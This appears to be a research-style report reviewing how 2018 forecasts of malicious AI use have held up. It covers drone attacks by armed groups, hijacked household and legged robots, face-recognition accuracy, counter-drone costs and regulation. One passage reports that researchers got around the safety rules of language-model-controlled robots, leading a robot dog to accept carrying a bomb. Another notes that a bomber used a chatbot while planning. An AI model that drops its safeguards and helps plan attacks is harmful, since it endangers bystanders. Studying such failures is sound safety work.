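The SweepBot story depends on people letting a strange robot into a secure building. Brundage and colleagues cited an experiment on this, *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), by Serena Booth and colleagues at Harvard University. The researchers placed a small wheeled robot outside student dormitories that only residents could unlock, and one of them secretly steered it from nearby. The robot asked passers-by to let it in. In one version it instead waited inside and asked to be let out, and in another it carried food and posed as a delivery machine for an invented company, Robot Grub.

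| Situation | Helped the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lone passer-by, robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Lone passer-by, robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Group of people, robot asks to enter | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Lone passer-by, robot poses as food delivery | 16 of 21 | 76% |

People were far more willing to let the robot in when they were in a group or when it was disguised as a food delivery. The disguise raised the share of lone passers-by who opened the door from about a fifth to three quarters, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Of the eight people who thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, seven let it in. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that suspicion alone does not stop people from letting a robot in.

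It is uncertain how far this applies to a finance ministry. The participants were students at one university, not security guards, and they had no instructions about robots. The robot's novelty may also have affected the result. People used to delivery robots might let them in more readily, or might be better at spotting a fake. A person was driving the robot, so the experiment tested human trust rather than artificial intelligence. It supports the part of the scenario in which the robot gets into the building, but it did not test whether a robot could then find a particular minister on its own.

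Brundage and colleagues also expected attackers to take over other people's robots. Security failures since 2024 show that this is possible with household robots. In May 2024 strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. One family in Minnesota heard racist abuse from theirs, and another vacuum chased its owners' dog in Los Angeles, Australia's ABC reported that October. In February 2026 The Verge described a hobbyist who had wanted only to steer his own DJI vacuum and found he could access about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live cameras.

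Legged robots have had similar problems. In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that an outsider could take complete control of several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that a hijacked robot could then infect others nearby. This closely matches the warning that one trick could defeat every robot running the same software. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania showed a different weakness in 2024 by getting around the safety rules of three robots controlled by language models. A wheeled robot accepted an instruction to look for the place where a bomb would do the most harm, and a robot dog accepted an instruction to carry a bomb.

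None of these failures is known to have injured anyone. A robot vacuum can spy on a household, but it is too small and weak to do much physical damage, and it cannot open a door or climb most stairs. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with a software update. Humanoid robots would be more dangerous, but Muir says that videos of them running and dancing are stage-managed. The robots remain far from ready for a battlefield.

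### Face recognition

Face recognition works very well on passport-style photographs and less well on people walking past a camera. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by police in London and South Wales, with stationary cameras close to the crowd. At the setting the laboratory examined most closely, the system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist as they walked by. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 faces on the list, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 faces.

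Recognising faces from a drone is harder because the camera looks down at them, often from far away and while moving. Hwai-Jung Hsu and Kuan-Ta Chen found in a 2015 study that two commercial systems could do it, but performed worse as the distance and the downward angle grew. US intelligence agencies have since paid for research on recognising people from towers, drones and long range, including FarSight, a system that combines the face with body shape and gait. Feng Liu and colleagues reported in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) that a new version correctly accepted 34 percentage points more genuine matches than its 2023 predecessor when both were set to make one false match per 1,000 comparisons. The predecessor must therefore have missed more than a third of genuine matches, even though it also used body shape and gait.

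A false-match rate of one in 1,000 sounds small, but it matters a great deal in a crowd. Suppose a drone searches 10,000 people for one target, with a 90% chance of recognising the target and one false match per 1,000 bystanders:

- expected correct matches: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- expected false matches: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- share of matches that are right: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

A drone that attacked whoever it matched would attack the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve. This result depends heavily on both the false-match rate and the size of the crowd. At the British system's better rate of one false match in 60,000, about 84% of matches would be right. With only 20 people present, even the poorer system would be right about 98% of the time. The scenario that drew the most publicity, a drone searching for one face in a crowd, is therefore among the hardest. An attacker willing to kill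 bystanders could tolerate many errors, but would also have less reason to use face recognition.

No public record documents a drone killing in which face recognition picked out the victim. The closest wartime evidence comes from Gaza, where AI helped choose targets but did not guide the weapon to a face. Israel's Lavender software used surveillance data to rank residents by how likely they were to be militants, and produced a list of more than 37,000 names. The army approved its use although a check of a random sample had found a 10% error rate, according to Rebecca Gordon's essay *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), which draws on reporting by +972 Magazine. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel also used face recognition at checkpoints, and The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the technology had wrongly flagged some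 civilians as wanted militants. Those civilians were detained and interrogated, which gave people a chance to notice the errors.

### From armies to small groups

Armies can tolerate failure rates that would ruin a small group's plot because they have more drones to launch. Some of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack did not explode, but Russia launched more in waves. A state intelligence service ran Ukraine's attack on the airfields, which Zelensky said took more than 18 months to prepare. Ukrainian companies also train recognition software on battlefield footage, some of which the armed forces supply, and have to keep updating the software as the enemy changes its camouflage. A terrorist group would struggle to match this support even if it had the same drones.

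Small groups come closest to matching armies in software. Winberg pointed out in *We have the technology* that the attack on the airfields used freely available software, and CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on public tools to save time and money. Brundage and colleagues expected this rapid spread, but it does not extend to explosives, test ranges or experienced crews.

Armies also want autonomy to get past jamming, which terrorists often do not face. Constant jamming drove much of the progress in Ukraine, but it is rare over a city at peace. Without jamming, a piloted drone can do most of what an autonomous one can, and automation mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. Military results may therefore exaggerate how much AI would add to an attack by a small group, and they provide very little evidence of how dangerous that group would be with an ordinary drone.

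## What attackers have done and how defences have changed

Armed groups were already attacking with piloted drones when Brundage and colleagues published their forecast in 2018. *On the Horizon*, a March 2025 article in CTC Sentinel, dates the Islamic State's breakthrough to the period from 2014, when the group began arming shop-bought drones in large numbers. A US commander recalled 12 of them overhead at once during the battle for Mosul in 2016. Hamas flew at least two drones into Israel during the 2014 war, and Israeli forces shot both down. According to *Moving Targets*, published in the same journal in July 2025, the Islamic State's drones caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious harm, and US jamming stopped most of them.

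### Attacks and plots since 2018

Public accounts of the five attacks below do not document AI choosing a target in any of them.

| Attack | Drones | Casualties | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bases in Syria, 5–6 January 2018 | 13 | None, according to Russia | Syrian rebels |
| President Nicolás Maduro, Caracas, 4 August 2018 | 2 | 7 soldiers injured | Venezuelan dissidents |
| Military academy in Homs, Syria, 5 October 2023 | Unknown | At least 89 killed, over 300 wounded | Unclaimed; Syria blamed "terrorist" groups |
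| Police helicopter in Amalfi, Colombia, 21 August 2025 | 1 | 13 police officers killed | Dissidents from the former FARC rebel army |
| Army camp at Gao airport, Mali, 11 March 2026 | About 25 | Unclear | Azawad Liberation Front |

In the dispute over "Slaughterbots", Scharre had cited the attack on the Russian bases. Russia said it had shot down seven of the drones and taken electronic control of the other six. It also said the drones had followed preset routes. If so, they needed no pilots but were not autonomous weapons.

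The attempt on Maduro is the closest real event to the SweepBot story. Someone used commercial drones to try to kill a prominent politician from a distance. But people apparently steered both drones, and Maduro was unhurt.

The Homs attack was far deadlier, though it is uncertain how many of the deaths the drones caused. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), which includes the attack in a count of non-state drone attacks, reports that the attackers also used missiles.

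The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali, attacked Gao with drones in two waves. A Russian air-defence system intercepted most of the first wave but failed against the second. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) calls this a swarm, but acknowledges in a footnote that it does not meet the definitions used by NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security. Those definitions require drones that are autonomous and communicate with one another in flight, so the Gao operation is better described as a mass attack.

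In Europe and the United States, the newest cases are mostly plots that the police stopped. In October 2025, Belgian prosecutors announced arrests in Antwerp over a suspected plan to attack politicians, including Prime Minister Bart De Wever. They said there were signs that the suspects wanted to build a drone that could carry a load. In July 2026, a US grand jury indicted eight men over an alleged plan to attack a cage-fighting show at the White House with explosive drones and snipers. Law enforcement had learned of the threat on 10 June, four days before the event. It is unclear from the court records how close the men came to being able to carry it out, according to *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (Smyth and Tucker, 2026).

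In *The ungoverned sky*, written for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) found that the number of violent extremist plots involving drones had risen sharply over five years. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) described a similar trend among lone attackers and small cells, including Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists. The number of plots counted depends partly on how hard police look for them, and a plotter who mentions a drone may be far from able to use one.

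### Why large attacks are rare

The most detailed study of attacks with several drones, *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022), is a threat assessment rather than a count of incidents. Kallenborn and his colleagues reviewed research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power and weapons of mass destruction, then assessed which groups would have the motive and ability to use many drones at once. They thought such attacks would attract terrorists because the drones could kill many people, hit targets precisely, generate publicity and keep the attackers out of danger. They weighed these advantages against the skills required, the steep learning curve and the risk of failure. They considered jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely users.

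In a shorter article, *Swarming Terror* (2022), the same three researchers argued that the main difficulty is control. A terrorist can easily buy 50 drones, but most cells have only a handful of people to fly them. The researchers cited work suggesting that one person's performance drops sharply beyond about four drones. A large group could train more pilots, but coordinating a dozen of them is hard. Software could remove the limit, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted, but it requires skills that an ordinary drone attack does not. The researchers also asked why a terrorist would use a swarm when a truck can carry a far larger bomb.

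Evidence from Africa partly contradicts Kallenborn and colleagues. Lyammouri and Milnes studied 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in the Sahel and neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. They judged that a shortage of drones, not of ability, probably kept these groups from carrying out more damaging attacks. The two findings may describe different attackers. A small cell in a rich country can order drones online but has few people to fly them. An insurgent army has recruits and time to train them, but it loses drones faster than it can replace them. The largest attack in the region also came from a separatist group, not one of the jihadist groups that Kallenborn and colleagues considered most likely to act.

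The African groups seem to have improved mainly by training people. Lyammouri and Milnes classed about 71% of operators as basic in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Skilled pilots became more common, and the researchers associated them with more casualties. If automation were replacing skill, as the 2018 report predicted, skilled pilots should matter less over time.

### What the counts show

Haugstvedt found 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state actors from 2006 to 2023, 91% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Groups with ties to Iran carried out just over half. Attackers used a single drone in 79% of attacks. The largest recorded attack used 17 drones, which Yemen's Houthi movement sent against a Saudi military base in June 2021. The defenders reportedly shot down all 17.

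Casualties were known for a little over half the attacks. In 623 of them, drones and the weapons used alongside them killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. The Homs attack and a Houthi drone and missile attack that killed 111 soldiers in Marib, Yemen, in January 2020 account for 200 of those deaths. Without those two, the average falls to about 0.47. Most drone attacks in these data killed nobody or very few people, and about half were aimed at military targets.

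Newer counts show drone attacks spreading to many more groups. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by ACLED, a non-profit that collects data on political violence, reports that 469 non-state armed groups used drones in attacks at least once in the preceding five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The count includes gangs and small militias as well as insurgents. In Iraq, Iran-backed militias attacked about ten times as often during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel as in any earlier conflict, according to Knights, Almeida and Smith in CTC Sentinel (2026). That comparison covers all their attacks, not only those with drones. In July 2026 the US military counted more than 30 drone attacks by Iran-aligned groups in 72 hours and said that those on US forces had failed (CENTCOM, *U.S., Saudi Forces Strike Iran-Backed Terrorist Sites in Iraq*, 2026).

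These totals are inexact. The Guardian reported that ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. Both sources show a steep rise, but the ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's. In Mexico, officials reported far more cartel attacks than Haugstvedt could verify. Comparing years within one dataset is therefore a safer way to judge the trend than comparing figures from different datasets.

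Even so, the trend is hard to dispute. *On the Horizon* described 2018 to 2024 as a plateau in which most groups copied the Islamic State's methods, with the Houthis' long-range drones as the main exception, and predicted that the war in Ukraine would end it. The attacks in Mali and Colombia since then are consistent with that prediction, but a simpler explanation also fits, that drones got cheaper and more groups bought them.

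### Autonomous weapons

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a non-state actor attacking with an autonomous weapon. Neither Haugstvedt nor Lyammouri and Milnes identify one. Some groups have used drones that fly without a pilot, such as the Houthis' long-range models, but these generally fly to a location that a person chose before launch.

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An autonomous drone and a piloted one can look identical from the ground, and the explosion often destroys the computer that would show which it was. Ukrainian investigators reached their conclusion about the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia only after studying the software, with the support of a wartime state's laboratories. Most attacks on remote outposts in Mali are never investigated that closely. Armed groups publish footage, but they choose what to show. Lyammouri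 and Milnes describe videos in which Azawad Liberation Front operators adjust a "lock" on a target as it moves for cover. That could mean software was helping to track the target, though the researchers took it as a sign of the operators' skill.

Investigators sometimes cannot establish whether a drone was used. When Islamic State fighters attacked the airport and air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in late January 2026, some reports described explosives delivered by drone and others described only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*). Datasets of drone attacks also lack details. Haugstvedt could not determine the target in about a quarter of attacks or the outcome in 12%, and his published categories do not include how autonomously a drone flew.

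### Chatbots as planning aids

At least one attacker has used a chatbot to prepare, a use of AI that the physical scenarios in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" leave out. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US soldier, shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion slightly injured seven people. Police said he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT while preparing the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had responded with information that was already public and with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

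The physical scenarios in the 2018 report put AI inside the weapon, whereas Livelsberger used it as an adviser and did not need an autonomous vehicle to do harm. It is unclear whether the chatbot made any difference, since he had years of military training and could have searched the web instead. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members suggest that a chatbot might matter more to someone without that background. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, has identified significant gaps in AI companies' safeguards that terrorists could exploit, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a summary for the US water industry.

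### Controls on makers, sellers and users

Brundage and colleagues hoped that governments could use the drone industry's concentration to make attacks harder. The Chinese company DJI had about 70% of the world market in 2018, so a rule binding DJI would cover most consumer drones. *Moving Targets* gives the same share for 2025. The opportunity therefore lasted longer than Brundage and colleagues feared, but neither DJI nor the US government used it as the 2018 report had suggested.

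In January 2025 DJI loosened its main restriction in the United States, where its software had stopped many drones from flying near airports and other sensitive places. The company replaced those blocks with warnings that pilots could dismiss, arguing that operators were responsible for their flights. The change might not have mattered to an attacker determined enough to defeat the old system, but that system had also stopped careless people, whose flights make hostile ones harder to spot.

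In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made drones, citing national security, but let models it had already approved stay on sale. The ban may reduce spying or dependence on China, but it does little about the drones Americans already own. If it succeeds in creating more manufacturers, regulators will have more companies to supervise.

Sales controls have changed less, and most countries still let an adult buy a small drone without a background check. The 2018 report compared possible limits on dangerous drones to limits on guns, and Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek wanted sellers to check customers who buy drones in bulk. Sales restrictions would miss much of the problem in Myanmar, where armed groups build and modify drones themselves. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed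 groups*, attribute the speed of this to widely available commercial components and openly shared knowledge. Open sharing also limits controls on software, though an AI company can still refuse a request to a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

Registration rules for drone users have become stricter. In March 2024, the United States began fully enforcing a rule that most registered drones must broadcast their identity and location. The broadcasts help police find careless hobbyists but are much less useful against someone planning a murder. *Moving Targets* reports that soldiers in Ukraine disable such broadcasts on consumer drones on an industrial scale.

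Explosives control has probably prevented more attacks in peaceful countries than any rule about drones. According to *Moving Targets*, munitions are usually the hardest part of an operation, and skilled bomb-makers are scarce. The control is imperfect, though. In 2019 an American, Jason Muzzicato, used a DJI drone to drop homemade bombs on his former girlfriend's house. Prosecutors also allege that the men in the White House case had begun collecting explosives along with drones and guns. There, the authorities' advance warning mattered more than any restriction on what the men could buy. Explosives control offers almost no protection in Mali or Syria, where armed groups have military weapons.

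### Rules on autonomous weapons

Brundage and colleagues thought a strong ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

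The prediction about a ban has held for more than eight years. A treaty would not restrain terrorists directly, but it could reduce the stock of autonomous weapons that a group might steal or receive from a sponsor. That could matter a good deal, because many drone attacks come from groups that Iran supports.

### Physical defences

Defenders in the United States have gained legal powers and money. In 2022, Kallenborn and colleagues noted that only certain federal authorities could operate counter-drone systems, partly because jammers can also disrupt legitimate signals. In December 2025, Congress extended the power to trained state and local police. The federal government also set aside $500 million in grants for state and local counter-drone work, with the first half going to states hosting 2026 World Cup matches and to the Washington area. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the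 US military's counter-drone task force, said in June 2026 that "the homeland is no longer sanctuary", according to WaterISAC.

Defenders have also intercepted a larger share of drone attacks, at least where rich armies operate the defences. Haugstvedt's earlier study found an interception rate of 21%. Adding newer attacks raised it to 37%, so the rate among the newer attacks alone must have been higher than that. But many of those drones were flying towards Saudi Arabia, Israel or Western warships, which have some of the best air defences in the world.

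In the Sahel, counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes studied. In their simulation, an integrated defence system cut expected losses by 48% to 89%, depending on the kind of site. The reduction was smallest for pipelines, because equipment at a pumping station cannot protect the pipe between stations. These results are simulated, but they are consistent with the 2018 report's warning about uneven protection.

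Cost explains part of this unevenness. *Moving Targets* puts the price of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia launches at Ukraine by the thousand, at perhaps $35,000. A shot from a shoulder-launched Stinger missile costs $480,000:

- cost-exchange ratio with one missile: $480,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 14
- cost-exchange ratio if it takes two missiles: $960,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 27

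Larger missiles cost even more relative to the drones they shoot down. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, and even at $2 million it would cost about 57 times as much as its target. Ukraine has therefore relied heavily on cheaper methods, including machine-gun teams, jamming and, increasingly, small drones that intercept other drones.

Ukrainian manufacturers have offered these interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, so stopping a large drone no longer has to cost more than launching one. At $3,000, the ratio against a Shahed is about 0.09, and it stays below 1 even if ten interceptors miss for every one that hits. These ratios leave out the radars and crews, which can cost much more than the interceptors.

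Small drones are harder to defend against. *Moving Targets* prices the kind used for much of the killing in Ukraine at under $500, so the same $3,000 interceptor would cost more than six times as much as its target. A defender may be willing to pay that to save a crowd or an airliner. A city would have more difficulty keeping an interceptor, a sensor and a trained crew close enough to respond in time, since a small drone launched from a nearby street may arrive within a minute or two.
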